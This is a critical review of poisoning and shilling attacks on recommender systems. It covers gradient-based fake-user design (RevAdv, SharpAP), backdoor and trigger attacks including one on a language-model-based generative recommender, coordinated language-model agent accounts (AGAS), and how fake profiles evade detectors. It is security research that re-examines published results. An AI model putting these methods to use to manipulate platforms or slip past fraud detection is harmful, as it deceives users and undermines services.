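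*ARLib* (Ma, Wang and Li), a software library for poisoning attacks, classifies PoisonRec as black-box. The attack is slow because a reward arrives only after the service has trained on the new clicks, so a service that retrains every night allows 365 trials a year. The attacker also can't see genuine users' lists. *RecAD* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2023), another library, describes black-box feedback as coming from a few "spy users" among the service's customers. These spy users' lists may not be typical.

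With a surrogate, the attacker can retrain at will instead of waiting for the service to retrain. Attackers can also combine a surrogate with queries. ModelExtractionAttack (2021) queries the service, trains a surrogate to imitate its answers, and then develops the attack on the surrogate.

### RevAdv and the missing half of the gradient

The best-known surrogate attack is RevAdv, which Tang and colleagues published in 2020. It uses WRMF, a form of matrix factorisation that fits the whole table of clicks and non-clicks and gives the clicks extra weight. The attacker wants to minimise

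$$A=-\sum_u\ln\frac{e^{\hat{y}_{ut}}}{\sum_i e^{\hat{y}_{ui}}}$$

which falls as the target *t* outscores the rest of the catalogue for each genuine user *u*. To improve the fake clicks M̃, the attacker needs to know how *A* responds to them:

$$\frac{dA}{d\tilde{M}}=\frac{\partial A}{\partial\tilde{M}}+\frac{\partial A}{\partial\Theta^*}\cdot\frac{d\Theta^*}{d\tilde{M}}$$

The term ∂A/∂M̃ covers any direct effect of the clicks on the predictions, with the trained parameters Θ* held fixed. The product after it covers the effect of the clicks on training. Tang and colleagues found that four earlier attacks had left out this product. In matrix factorisation, fake clicks act only through training, so ∂A/∂M̃ is zero and only the product remains.

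Their criticism applies to some of those attacks more than others. PGA included part of the effect on training, and the 2018 attack on random walks had no such effect to include, because the recommender it targets has no trained parameters.

RevAdv obtains the missing product by recording the training run and working backwards through it, which is called unrolling. Suppose the target's embedding is a single number *q*, and each training step moves it a fifth of the way towards the value *x* of a fake click:

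$$q_l=0.8\,q_{l-1}+0.2\,x$$

The last step passes on 0.2 of any change in *x*. The step before it contributes 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the one before that 0.128. Together, the last five steps account for 0.67 of the change, the last ten for 0.89, and a long run of steps for nearly all of it.

Recording every training step takes a lot of memory, so RevAdv unrolls only the last steps. On artificial data with 900 genuine users and 100 fake ones, unrolling all 100 steps gave a top-ten hit ratio of 0.568, and unrolling the last 5% gave 0.368. Tang and colleagues unrolled 10% in their tests on real data.

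Those tests used Gowalla, with 131 fake users and a hit whenever one of five target items appeared in a user's top 50. Each cell shows the hit ratio before and after the attack:

| Popularity of the targets | WRMF (the surrogate) | NeuMF | Item-based neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 5% | 10.1% → 14.1% | 11.8% → 12.5% | 15.0% → 25.5% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | 3.5% → 5.9% | 2.9% → 5.8% | 2.2% → 8.1% |
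| 50th to 75th percentile | 0.7% → 2.9% | 1.1% → 2.6% | 1.7% → 2.3% |
| Bottom half | 0.05% → 1.8% | 0.2% → 1.8% | 0.7% → 1.9% |

The fake users worked on models they were not designed for, including one with no embeddings and one that scores items by distance instead of a dot product. Tang and colleagues infer that fake users move the target item closer to genuine users in the embedding space, which would help it under either scoring method. They also conclude that unpopular items are harder to promote. This holds for WRMF when gains are measured in percentage points, but on NeuMF the most popular targets gained least.

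It is less clear that the better gradient caused the transfer. RevAdv usually transferred much better than an older-style attack on WRMF, but the two attacks also trained the surrogate by different methods. Tang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison on a second surrogate, an autoencoder, by running the attack with and without unrolling. The autoencoder takes clicks as inputs, so the partial gradient can capture their direct effect. In most cases, unrolling did not improve transfer. A more exact gradient finds fake users that work better against the surrogate, but they may not work better against other models.

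### SharpAP and the worst nearby model

Xie and colleagues make this their starting point in 2026. They argue that fake users designed on one surrogate overfit to it, as a student might who had memorised one exam paper. Ideally, the attacker would find the well-trained victim model on which the attack works worst and improve the fake users against that one. Nobody can search all possible models, so SharpAP searches only small changes to the surrogate's own embeddings:

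$$\min_{\tilde{M}}\;\max_{\lVert\Delta\rVert\le\varepsilon}\;A(\Theta^*+\Delta)\quad\text{where}\quad\Theta^*=\arg\min_{\Theta}L(\Theta;M,\tilde{M})$$

This is the two-level poisoning problem with a third level in the middle. Training on genuine data M and fake data M̃ still produces the embeddings Θ*. The maximisation then shifts them by Δ, up to a total distance ε, to weaken the attack as much as possible. The outer minimisation finds fake users that keep the attack effective even after that shift.

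Solving the middle level exactly would be slow, so SharpAP takes one step. Over a short distance the attack loss is close to a straight slope, and the worst shift goes directly uphill:

$$A(\Theta^*+\Delta)\approx A(\Theta^*)+\nabla A\cdot\Delta,\qquad\hat{\Delta}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\nabla A}{\lVert\nabla A\rVert}$$

If there are only two parameters and the gradient is (3, 4), its length is 5. With ε at 0.05, the shift is (0.03, 0.04) and the attack loss rises by about 0.25.

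Suppose an attacker is choosing between two sets of fake users. The first has an attack loss of 1.0 on the surrogate and a gradient of length 10, so its loss after the shift is about 1.5. The second has a loss of 1.2 and a gradient of length 2, so its loss after the shift is about 1.3. RevAdv would select the first set because its loss on the surrogate is lower, while SharpAP would select the flatter second set because its loss after the shift is lower.

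The full procedure is:

1. Train the surrogate on the genuine and fake clicks.
2. Calculate the gradient of the attack loss with respect to the embeddings, and shift them by Δ̂.
3. At the shifted embeddings, calculate how the attack loss responds to each fake click, and update the clicks.
4. Let each fake user keep only the highest-valued items, up to the average number that genuine users have clicked.
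5. Return to step 1.

Step 2 is the only addition to RevAdv. It raised the running time on MovieLens-1M from 465 to 483 seconds. Because it changes only where the attacker evaluates the loss, it can also be added to other gradient attacks.

### How much SharpAP gains

With WRMF as the surrogate and an attack size of 1%, these were the hit ratios on MovieLens-1M, again for five targets and the top 20:

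| Victim model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF (the surrogate) | 0.0614 | 0.0743 | 0.0783 |
| BPR matrix factorisation | 0.0294 | 0.0333 | 0.0434 |
| LightGCN | 0.0417 | 0.0491 | 0.0642 |
| SGL | 0.0171 | 0.0196 | 0.0229 |
| SimGCL | 0.0152 | 0.0203 | 0.0234 |

On LightGCN, 60 fake users designed with RevAdv reach about 45 more people, and 60 designed with SharpAP reach about 135 more. The gain over no attack roughly triples on LightGCN and more than triples on BPR, but grows by only a third on WRMF. An attack that is meant to transfer should show this pattern. (Xie and colleagues credit SharpAP with boosts of 48% on BPR and 27% on WRMF. Those figures compare it with no attack. Compared with RevAdv, the boosts are 30% and 5%.)

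Xie and colleagues added SharpAP to five attacks, including CLeaR, and tested each on five victim models and three datasets. SharpAP raised the hit ratio in all 75 cases.

In absolute terms, the results on the larger datasets are more modest:

| Dataset | Victim model | No attack | RevAdv | RevAdv with SharpAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | WRMF | 1.19% | 1.35% | 1.42% |
| Gowalla | BPR matrix factorisation | 1.45% | 1.60% | 1.89% |
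| Gowalla | LightGCN | 0.99% | 1.65% | 2.13% |
| Amazon-book | WRMF | 0.162% | 0.182% | 0.193% |
| Amazon-book | BPR matrix factorisation | 0.116% | 0.125% | 0.140% |
| Amazon-book | LightGCN | 0.158% | 0.170% | 0.188% |

On Amazon-book, which has 52,643 genuine users, an attacker would have to run 526 accounts to reach about 16 more people on LightGCN. With RevAdv, the attacker would reach about 7.

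The Gowalla results also fit poorly with the idea that RevAdv overfits to its surrogate model. RevAdv raised the hit ratio by 13% on WRMF, the surrogate used to design its fake users, and by 67% on LightGCN, which was not used in the design. SharpAP improved on RevAdv's results for both models.

SharpAP's advantage over RevAdv is much larger when the target is already popular. With targets from the most popular 20% of films on MovieLens-1M, LightGCN's hit ratio was 0.1027 with RevAdv and 0.1326 with SharpAP, a difference of about 180 people. With targets from the other 80%, the ratios were 0.0078 and 0.0088, a difference of about six people. SharpAP would therefore add little for a seller with an obscure product, who has the most obvious reason to cheat.

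Xie and colleagues also tested whether attacks could promote films to the 1,705 women in the data but not to the 4,309 men. They measured success as the women's hit ratio minus the men's. For unpopular films on LightGCN, the difference was 0.0009 without an attack, 0.0056 with RevAdv and 0.0131 with SharpAP. If no men saw the target films, 0.0131 would mean that about 22 women did. But the difference also grows when fewer men see the films, so it does not measure how many women the attack reached.

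### Starting from LightGCN instead

If the surrogate's type matters, designing the fake users on LightGCN should help against LightGCN and hurt elsewhere. Xie and colleagues repeated the MovieLens-1M test this way:

| Victim model | RevAdv, from WRMF | RevAdv, from LightGCN | SharpAP, from WRMF | SharpAP, from LightGCN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRMF | 0.0743 | 0.0703 | 0.0783 | 0.0783 |
| BPR matrix factorisation | 0.0333 | 0.0311 | 0.0434 | 0.0434 |
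| LightGCN | 0.0491 | 0.0532 | 0.0642 | 0.0608 |
| SGL | 0.0196 | 0.0182 | 0.0229 | 0.0214 |

As expected, using LightGCN as the surrogate makes RevAdv more effective against LightGCN but less effective against the other models, even SGL, which uses the same propagation. Xie and colleagues attribute this to fake users that exploit peculiarities of one graph model.

With SharpAP, attacks on LightGCN did slightly better when the surrogate was a different model (a hit ratio of 0.0642) than when it was also LightGCN (0.0608). The difference is not large given the variation between runs, but it gives no reason to choose a graph surrogate. SharpAP also raised the hit ratio from 0.0532 to 0.0608 when surrogate and victim were both LightGCN, so some of its benefit may come from handling the randomness of retraining rather than from helping attacks transfer between different types of model.

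In the top two rows, SharpAP's results on WRMF and BPR are the same to four decimals whichever surrogate produced the fake users. Its scores on a second ranking measure also match. Two different sets of fake users would be very unlikely to give such close results on both models. A copying error seems more likely, so the surrogate's effect on those two models is uncertain.

### Does the theory explain the transfer?

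Xie and colleagues support SharpAP with a bound on the attack loss for a victim model with embeddings Θᵥ. If these lie within a distance ε of the surrogate's, and the slope of the attack loss changes no faster than a constant *C* allows, then

$$A(\Theta_v)\le A(\Theta^*)+\varepsilon\,\lVert\nabla A(\Theta^*)\rVert+\frac{C\varepsilon^2}{2}$$

An ordinary attack reduces only the A(Θ*) term on the right-hand side, while SharpAP also reduces the gradient term. The inequality is correct, but it applies only if a real victim model lies that close. Xie and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable because different recommenders learn embeddings from the same clicks, but they don't measure the distance.

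One reason to doubt it is that rotating all the embeddings together changes no scores, because a dot product depends only on the lengths of two embeddings and the angle between them. For example, a quarter turn moves a user from (0.9, 0.2) to (−0.2, 0.9), a western from (1.0, 0.1) to (−0.1, 1.0) and a musical from (0.1, 1.0) to (−1.0, 0.1). The user's scores are still 0.92 for the western and 0.29 for the musical, but the total distance between the old and new embeddings is 2.4, or 48 times the ε of 0.05 that Xie and colleagues use.

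Both versions fit the clicks equally well and give the same WRMF training loss, because that loss also depends only on dot products and lengths. The random starting values determine which version training reaches. Two copies of the same model, trained on the same data and making the same recommendations, could therefore violate the assumption by a wide margin.

The bound also holds under the weaker assumption that *some* rotation of the victim's embeddings lies within ε of the surrogate's, because rotation leaves the attack loss unchanged. But even then, 0.05 is a tiny distance. It limits the change to the embeddings of all MovieLens-1M's 9,246 genuine users and items together, which allows about 0.0005 per embedding if spread evenly.

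The victim's embeddings may not even be comparable to the surrogate's. If the surrogate's have 64 numbers and the victim's have 128, the distance between them is undefined. LightGCN also propagates its starting embeddings before scoring, so the same numbers produce different scores in LightGCN and WRMF. *A* is therefore no longer the same function on both sides of the inequality.

Improving an attack's worst-case loss can make its average loss worse. If its losses on two possible victim models are 1 and 5, the average is 3. Changing them to 3.5 and 4 lowers the worst-case loss but raises the average to 3.75.

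Xie and colleagues also plot the attack loss while adding random noise to the surrogate's embeddings, and the loss surface is smoother with SharpAP. But the noise is far larger than 0.05 and has no particular connection to the differences between recommenders.

The 75 improvements still stand. SharpAP may work for a less exact reason, by discouraging fake users whose effect depends on small accidents in one trained model. Someone could test the official explanation by rotating each victim's embeddings to match the surrogate's as closely as possible, measuring the remaining distance, and checking whether transfer gets worse as that distance grows.

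### Running the attacks under one protocol

Researchers who propose an attack choose the datasets, the targets and the settings of its rivals. RecAD and ARLib are meant to remove some of that freedom by running many attacks through the same code. In RecAD's main comparison, the fixed rules could use all the data, while the attacks that learn their fake users on a model saw only 20%. These are some of the hit ratios for the top 50:

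| Attack | Data seen | MovieLens-1M | Yelp | Amazon games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.0297 | 0.0375 | 0.0003 |
| Random | all | 0.0228 | 0.0214 | 0.0000 |
| Average | all | 0.0167 | 0.0169 | 0.0463 |
| Bandwagon | all | 0.0267 | 0.0257 | 0.0523 |
| RevAdv | 20% | 0.0459 | 0.0465 | 0.4278 |
| AUSH | 20% | 0.0434 | 0.0393 | 0.4392 |
| LegUP | 20% | 0.0283 | 0.0162 | 0.2286 |

AUSH and LegUP train neural networks to generate fake users who resemble genuine ones. RecAD lists RevAdv under the name AIA.

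Of the eight attacks in the full comparison, six made the target less visible on both MovieLens and Yelp. Only RevAdv and AUSH raised the target's hit ratio on all three datasets. Wang and colleagues suggest that random filler items can cause such failures. The failures could also come from the baseline, if every attack on a dataset was compared with the same attack-free run and that run happened to favour the targets. The comparison does not report variation between runs, so this cannot be ruled out.

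RevAdv performed well, which is useful evidence because RecAD's developers did not invent it. Its effect on Amazon games was much larger than is usual in this literature, raising the number of users with the target in their top 50 from about one to about 1,360, out of 3,179. The average item in that dataset has seven interactions, compared with 153 on MovieLens, so the result fits the older suspicion that sparse data are easier to attack.

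The ranking of attacks still depends on how one measures success. In the top ten on Amazon games, LegUP reached 0.1847, against 0.0441 for RevAdv and 0.0583 for AUSH, although Wang and colleagues call RevAdv and AUSH the best on every measure and dataset.

ARLib covers newer models. Ma and colleagues list ten recommenders, from matrix factorisation to XSimGCL, and 14 attacks, including PGA, DLAttack, PoisonRec and CLeaR. The 2024 survey by Wang and colleagues introduces the library and mentions a comparison of 15 attacks, but gives no figures from it. ARLib lists neither RevAdv nor SharpAP, and RecAD is older than SharpAP, so SharpAP lacks the kind of outside check that RevAdv has had.

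### Recommenders that generate item identifiers

All the victim models so far score each item and sort the catalogue by score. Some newer recommenders instead give each item a short code, write a user's history as a sequence of codes, and have a language model generate the next item's code piece by piece. Similar items can share part of a code. In one dataset of industrial supplies, a digital caliper is 104-186-66 and a digital angle gauge is 104-196-253.

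In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) tested poisoning on recommenders of this kind, built on a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. Their attacker wants to promote an unpopular target item to people who have just clicked a particular popular item, the *trigger*. Each fake history consists of a few opening items, then the trigger, then the target. The attacker cannot see genuine histories or any part of the model, but can send the service short histories and read the recommendations it returns.

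AlignPoison uses those answers to choose the opening items. It looks for openings after which the clean model already ranks the trigger highly, and prefers items that appear in many of the returned lists. Each opening *Q* gets a score *U* that combines the two signals, and the attack then draws openings with probability

$$\pi(Q)\propto e^{U(Q)/\alpha}$$

The constant α controls how evenly the attack spreads its fake histories. If two openings score 0.8 and 0.4, they receive 88% and 12% of the histories when α is 0.2, and 62% and 38% when α is 0.8.

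This attacker makes all its queries before adding any false data and never has to wait for the service to retrain, unlike an attacker who learns from rewards. On MicroLens, a dataset of short videos, the attack achieved nearly its full effect with a limit of 100 queries.

To see whether older methods work here, Zhang and colleagues adapted four of them to choose the opening items: random choice, popular items, co-visits, and DDSP, a 2025 attack on recommenders that predict a user's next click. They ran each with and without the trigger. The table shows how many percentage points the attack added to the target's hit ratio in the top ten, with fake histories making up 1% of the training data:

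| Opening items | Industrial, no trigger | Industrial, trigger | Office, no trigger | Office, trigger | MicroLens, no trigger | MicroLens, trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.1 | 43.3 | 0.0 | 33.5 | 1.3 | 9.8 |
| Popular | 3.2 | 24.0 | 1.1 | 5.0 | 0.4 | 5.8 |
| Co-visits | 1.5 | 24.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 5.0 |
| DDSP | 2.1 | 43.9 | 0.3 | 11.9 | 0.2 | 6.9 |
| AlignPoison | – | 52.4 | – | 33.9 | – | 23.0 |

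Putting the trigger directly before the target matters far more than anything else, because the model learns to predict the next item and the fake histories train it to predict the target after the trigger. On Office, a dataset of office products, AlignPoison's carefully chosen openings for these histories were hardly better than random ones. They helped more on MicroLens, and with half as many fake histories they helped on all three datasets.

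Zhang and colleagues measured these numbers only on histories that end with the trigger, so they are not comparable with ordinary hit ratios. If 2% of a service's users had just clicked the trigger, a rise of 43 points among them would reach 0.9% of all users. The columns without a trigger use the same histories, so they don't measure how widely an ordinary promotion attack would spread. Some of the small effects in those columns still match effects that count as successes elsewhere, such as the 2.25 points that SharpAP added on LightGCN with five targets.

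DDSP, which was optimised for an earlier kind of model, did not transfer well. With the trigger in place, it did about as well as random openings on Industrial and clearly worse on the other two datasets. The adaptation may partly explain this, since it replaces DDSP's optimised vectors with the nearest real items. Zhang and colleagues did not test PoisonRec, RevAdv or SharpAP. RevAdv and SharpAP would have needed changes anyway, because they produce unordered sets of clicks, and an attack's effect on these recommenders depends mostly on click order.

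## Attacks with few or realistic fake accounts

On a service with a million users, an attack size of 1% means opening and running 10,000 accounts. Some researchers have tried to use far fewer fake users. Others keep the usual number but make each one resemble a genuine customer, so that the platform is less likely to notice. In tests by their inventors, most of these attacks promote their targets better than older ones do, but the claims about cost and stealth are less well supported.

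### A single fake user

*Single-Node Trigger Backdoor Attacks in Graph-Based Recommendation Systems* promotes 20 target items to a chosen group of users with one fake user. It uses a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that an attacker builds into a model during training and later sets off with a signal called the trigger. Here the fake user is the trigger. The attacker prepares a LightGCN in four steps:

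1. Average the embeddings of the target items and feed the result to a small neural network, which produces an embedding for the fake user.
2. Connect the fake user to every target item and run the propagation.
3. Train the small network and LightGCN together, so that the target items outscore other items for the chosen users while LightGCN still fits the genuine clicks.
4. Leave the fake user out of the graph until the attack should begin.

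An extra loss keeps the model inconspicuous before the attack. Without it, training pushed the pool of possible target items away from the chosen users. On Yelp, with the trigger absent, the exposure of these items fell from 0.118 to 0.063 without the extra loss and to 0.100 with it.

After the fake user was added, at least 99% of the chosen users had target items in their top ten on all four datasets, and target items filled 71% to 92% of the top-ten places. AutoAttack, the earlier attack on chosen groups, reached 81% to 87% of these users with 10% fake users.

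According to the paper, the damage to ordinary recommendations is about 5%, but its reported relative losses of accuracy are 4% on MovieLens, 5% on Yelp, 6% on Gowalla and 15% on Amazon data. These figures cover all users together, so they don't show how much of the loss affected people outside the chosen group.

The single fake user here cannot be compared with the 60 or 131 in earlier tests, because this attacker takes part in training the recommender and sets the fake user's embedding directly. An ordinary account gets whatever embedding the platform's training produces. In LightGCN, a fake user with 20 clicks passes 11% of its embedding to a target item with three genuine ratings. Propagation is linear, so an embedding ten times as long moves the item ten times as far, and one account can have the effect of many. The results therefore apply to an insider, or to someone who supplies a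 platform with a trained model, but not to a seller who can only open accounts.

### Promoting one item by way of another

*IndirectAD* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses ordinary fake users and no access to the platform's training. It relies on the idea that an obscure target item is hard to promote directly, but another item, called the trigger item, may be easy to promote to the same people. If the fake users click both, the recommender learns to associate them, and some of the trigger item's appeal passes to the target.

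The attacker trains a surrogate, WRMF, on half of the data. For each possible trigger item, the attacker takes a single optimisation step towards promoting it and records how far the attack loss falls. The item with the largest fall becomes the trigger item. The attacker then fills the fake profiles with random items, adds the trigger and the target, and adjusts the clicks to reduce

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{target}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{trigger}}$$

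where each term measures how far that item is from being recommended.

The victim models were WRMF and two autoencoders, ItemAE and Mult-VAE. Mao and colleagues tested no graph model. On Amazon Books, the attack aimed at a cluster of users with similar tastes. The reported hit ratios are all multiples of one in 1,050, so they convert neatly into people who had the target in their top 20:

| Fake users | Attack | WRMF | ItemAE | Mult-VAE |
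|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | RevAdv | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | IndirectAD | 12 | 8 | 8 |
| 5 | RevAdv | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | IndirectAD | 4 | 1 | 5 |

Reaching a dozen people with ten fake users is efficient by the standards of this literature, but the task is easier when those people share tastes. With randomly chosen users, the hit ratio on WRMF fell from 1.14% to 0.40%.

Mao and colleagues say that the attack lowers the number of fake users needed from 1% of genuine users to 0.05%, a factor of twenty. The 1% is the size that earlier researchers usually chose, and the 0.05% is the smallest that Mao and colleagues tested. They ran neither attack at 1%, so their tests don't show that the attack gets the same result with a twentieth of the fake users.

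Another of their tests, which also used Amazon Books, WRMF and randomly chosen users, allows a better estimate because RevAdv did not fail this time. With ten fake users, RevAdv reached 0.31% of the users and IndirectAD 0.74%. With five, they reached 0.15% and 0.19%, a difference within the reported spread. By linear interpolation, IndirectAD would need about six fake users to match RevAdv's ten, which is a useful reduction but far less than twentyfold.

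On MovieLens-1M, with a budget of one or three fake users, the gains are hard to distinguish from chance. Mult-VAE's hit ratio rose from 6.41% to 6.72% with three fake users, but the hit ratio without an attack differed by more than that between the two sets of runs (6.41% and 7.04%).

It is also unclear how much promoting the trigger item contributes to the attack. Raising α from 0.1, which puts nearly all the weight on the trigger, to 0.9, which puts nearly all of it on the target, lowered the hit ratio only from 1.04% to 0.98%. Most of the effect may come from pairing the two items in the fake profiles.

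### Profiles that start from genuine users

Attackers can try to make fake users less conspicuous without reducing their number. *Attacking Recommender Systems with Augmented User Profiles* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduced AUSH, which copies some of a genuine user's ratings into a fake profile as filler. A neural network called the generator then adds ratings for a few selected items, such as popular films in the target's genre, and AUSH gives the target the top rating.

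The generator learns by competing with a second network, the discriminator, which tries to tell fake profiles from genuine ones:

$$\min_G\max_D\;\mathbb{E}\big[\ln D(\mathbf{x})\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[\ln\big(1-D(G(\mathbf{x}_{\text{in}}))\big)\big]$$

D gives the probability that a profile is genuine, **x** is a genuine profile and **x**ᵢₙ is the copied part. D and G form a generative adversarial network. Training D to distinguish genuine profiles from fakes raises the sum, and training G to make the fakes more convincing lowers it. AUSH adds a loss for failing to reproduce the original user's ratings of the selected items, and another that pushes the generated ratings of those items upwards, so that the fake users resemble users who like these items.

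Lin and colleagues tested AUSH on two factorisation models and two autoencoders, all of which predict star ratings, but not on any graph model. Copying real tastes helped a lot on some models and hardly at all on others. With 50 fake users on MovieLens 100K, about 5% of users, AUSH put random target films in 20% of top-ten lists on a user-based autoencoder, compared with 2% for the average attack. On a plain factorisation model the two attacks were almost level (18.5% against 17.9%), and on an item-based autoencoder AUSH was slightly behind.

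*Ready for Emerging Threats to Recommender Systems?* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2021) introduces GOAT, an attack that also starts from a genuine profile. It samples most of the items from that profile and fills any gaps with items that people have rated alongside them. A generative adversarial network then produces the ratings. Its generator uses a graph convolution, which makes each item's rating depend on a weighted sum over the other items in the profile. This is meant to avoid profiles that contain only extreme ratings. For example, if two items started with five stars and one star, and each took half its value from the other, both would end up with three.

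The graph is part of the attack, so GOAT can target any type of recommender. Wu and colleagues tried it on matrix factorisation with the BPR loss, on APR (a version of BPR trained to withstand small changes to its embeddings), on NeuMF and on the graph model NGCF. They did not use LightGCN. These are the hit ratios in the top ten for a single target on Douban, a film dataset with 2,848 users:

| Fake users | Attack | BPR | APR | NeuMF | NGCF |
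|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Average attack | 1.2% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.1% |
| 5% | AUSH | 17.6% | 19.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% |
| 5% | Influence-function attack | 39.5% | 1.5% | 6.6% | 2.7% |
| 5% | GOAT | 63.6% | 88.7% | 11.2% | 3.1% |
| 1% | GOAT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.04% |

With 142 fake users, GOAT reached about 1,800 people on BPR but only 88 on NGCF. With 28 fake users, it reached nobody on the first three models and one person on NGCF. When the attack promoted ten items at once, its hit ratio on NGCF was 0.17%, compared with 0.15% for both AUSH and the influence-function attack.

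NGCF was the hardest model to attack on Douban, which is some evidence against the idea that propagation makes recommenders easier to poison. But it was not the hardest on Ciao, a dataset of product reviews, where the single-target attack did better on NGCF (1.5%) than on NeuMF (0.5%).

Wu and colleagues credit the graph convolution with much of GOAT's success, but they did not test the choice of items and the ratings separately. If the tests turned ratings into clicks, they discarded the smoothed ratings, just as the 2021 tests on NeuMF discarded PGA's ratings. In that case, GOAT's lead came from its choice of items.

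### Fake users from a diffusion model

Qiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable and Stealthy Shilling Attacks via Dispersive Latent Diffusion*, criticise adversarial networks for producing fake users who are too much alike. Their attack, DLDA, uses a diffusion model, the kind of model behind many image generators. The attacker sees a random quarter of the data and trains a recommender such as LightGCN on it to get embeddings. The diffusion model then learns to repair the embeddings of active genuine users after the attacker has mixed in noise:

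$$\mathbf{z}_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,\mathbf{z}_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$$

Here **z**₀ is a genuine user's embedding, **ε** is random noise, and *a*ₜ falls as the step *t* increases. At *a*ₜ = 0.64, the result is 0.8 times the embedding plus 0.6 times the noise. The model learns to estimate the noise, so it can start from pure noise and remove a little at a time until something like a user's embedding remains. The embeddings of the target item and of a genuine user who has clicked it guide each step.

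To get clicks from the new embedding, the attacker scores every item against it and keeps the highest-scoring ones. The number of items varies at random from one fake user to the next, as it does among genuine users. A further loss spreads the fake users out:

$$L_{\text{disp}}=\ln\,\mathbb{E}_{i\ne j}\Big[e^{-\lVert\mathbf{m}_i-\mathbf{m}_j\rVert^2/\tau}\Big]$$

The vectors **m** are the diffusion model's internal representations of the fake users. With τ at 0.5, a pair of fake users contributes 0.61 to the average if they are 0.5 apart and 0.14 if they are 1 apart.

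Qiao and colleagues tested DLDA on graph models only: NGCF, LightGCN, SimGCL and two newer ones, EGCF and LightCCF. They also ran AUSH on all five. The hit ratios for LightGCN, with 1% fake users, five unpopular targets and the top 50, were:

| Dataset | No attack | Random | Bandwagon | AUSH | GSPAttack | CLeaR | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K | 1.01% | 1.70% | 1.78% | 1.58% | 1.68% | 1.75% | 2.20% |
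| MovieLens-1M | 0.02% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.26% | 0.22% | 0.23% | 0.30% |
| Douban | 0.01% | 0.09% | 0.22% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 0.26% | 0.29% |

DLDA outperformed the other attacks on every dataset, by small margins. On MovieLens-1M, it reached about 18 people, compared with 16 for AUSH. On MovieLens 100K, AUSH did worse than choosing filler items at random. The margins were larger on NGCF, where DLDA's hit ratio was about twice that of the next-best attack on both MovieLens-1M (0.83% against 0.39%) and Douban (0.80% against 0.40%).

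### Groups of language-model agents

Other attacks use language models to run the fake accounts. AgentSA gives each account its own agent, a program in which the model chooses actions and reacts to the results. AgentAttack uses a language model to choose among ready-made profiles from older attacks. *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) presents AGAS, in which a coordinating agent assigns each fake user a role for the next round. Some fake users explore which items the service responds to, some promote the target, some rate ordinary items, and some do nothing. The coordinator, which trains no model of its own, sees the recommendations that its own fake users receive and changes the roles when the target stops rising.

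AGAS also tries to infer what type of recommender it is attacking. If promoting the target directly soon improves its rank, the coordinator treats the recommender as a model without a graph. Otherwise, it treats it as a graph model and looks for filler items that connect the target to genuine users. This test is questionable because even the random attack had a larger effect on LightGCN than on matrix factorisation when Xie and colleagues tested both models on Gowalla.

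On BPR matrix factorisation with MovieLens 100K, AGAS put an unpopular target in 4.0% of top-ten lists, compared with 1.4% for AgentAttack with the same number of fake users and 0.2% without an attack. In ten such tests on models without propagation, AGAS scored 2.4 to 2.9 times as high as the best rival. Nguyen and colleagues also attacked LightGCN, NGCF, SimGCL, XSimGCL, EGCF and LightCCF, and report that AGAS beat its rivals across the different types of model. On LightGCN with MovieLens 100K, two of those rivals, CLeaR and AgentSA, reached 1.39% and 1.42%.

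### How hard are the fake users to detect?

Lin and colleagues call AUSH "virtually undetectable". They tested it with one unsupervised detector, which was not trained on examples of AUSH's fake users. The detector starts from a few suspicious actions and spreads the suspicion through the graph of users and items. It caught fewer of AUSH's fake users than of those in older attacks. It also did poorly, though less consistently, on a version of AUSH that copies genuine profiles but has no discriminator, so the copying seems to explain much of AUSH's stealth.

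The tests of GOAT were more demanding, because two of the three detectors were trained on labelled fake users. AUSH and GOAT were the hardest attacks to detect overall, but in some cases realism made no difference. With 1% fake users on Douban, one of the trained detectors failed to find the fake users of any attack, including the random one, and on Ciao the untrained detector found hardly any at any attack size. As the attacks grew, the detectors began to find GOAT's fake users too.

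Mao and colleagues used the same unsupervised detector as Lin and colleagues and measured its success by the AUC, the probability that a detector ranks a random fake user as more suspicious than a random genuine one. Guessing gives 0.5. The detector's AUC was at most 0.22 on IndirectAD, so it ranked fake users as less suspicious than genuine ones at least 78% of the time. Reversing its ranking would give an AUC of at least 0.78, so the low score doesn't show that the attack is hard to detect. A second detector, based on how often the items in a profile occur together elsewhere, detected IndirectAD more easily than the older RevAdv attack, with AUCs of 0.72 and 0.60 respectively.

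DLDA's results show a similar pattern. Qiao and colleagues measured stealth on MovieLens 100K, with only nine fake users. These are four of their seven measures:

| Measure | Genuine users | CLeaR | AUSH | DLDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the centre of the genuine users | 1.63 | 1.59 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| Normality score, one-class detector | -2.3 | -2.6 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Suspicion score, graph-based detector | 1.36 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.81 |
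| Links in a graph of similar users | 12.3 | 12.9 | 15.6 | 15.2 |

Qiao and colleagues count a short distance and a high normality score as signs of stealth. By their standard, AUSH beats DLDA on five of the seven measures. But the fake users of AUSH and DLDA are more typical than genuine users, which could itself make a platform suspicious. Six of the measures have a value for genuine users, and CLeaR's fake users come closest to it on five of them, although Qiao and colleagues describe them as easy to detect. None of the seven measures shows how many fake users a platform would catch or how many genuine users it would wrongly flag.

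Detection figures are available for five detectors on AGAS. On MovieLens 100K, one detector found 89% of AgentAttack's fake users but only 35% of AGAS's, and the other four showed similar gaps. That detector's overall accuracy on AGAS was 0.385. Combined with its precision and recall, this implies that about half of the tested accounts were fake, so random guessing would have been more accurate. A detector trained on examples of AGAS would be unlikely to do worse than chance, so the detectors were probably trained on something else.

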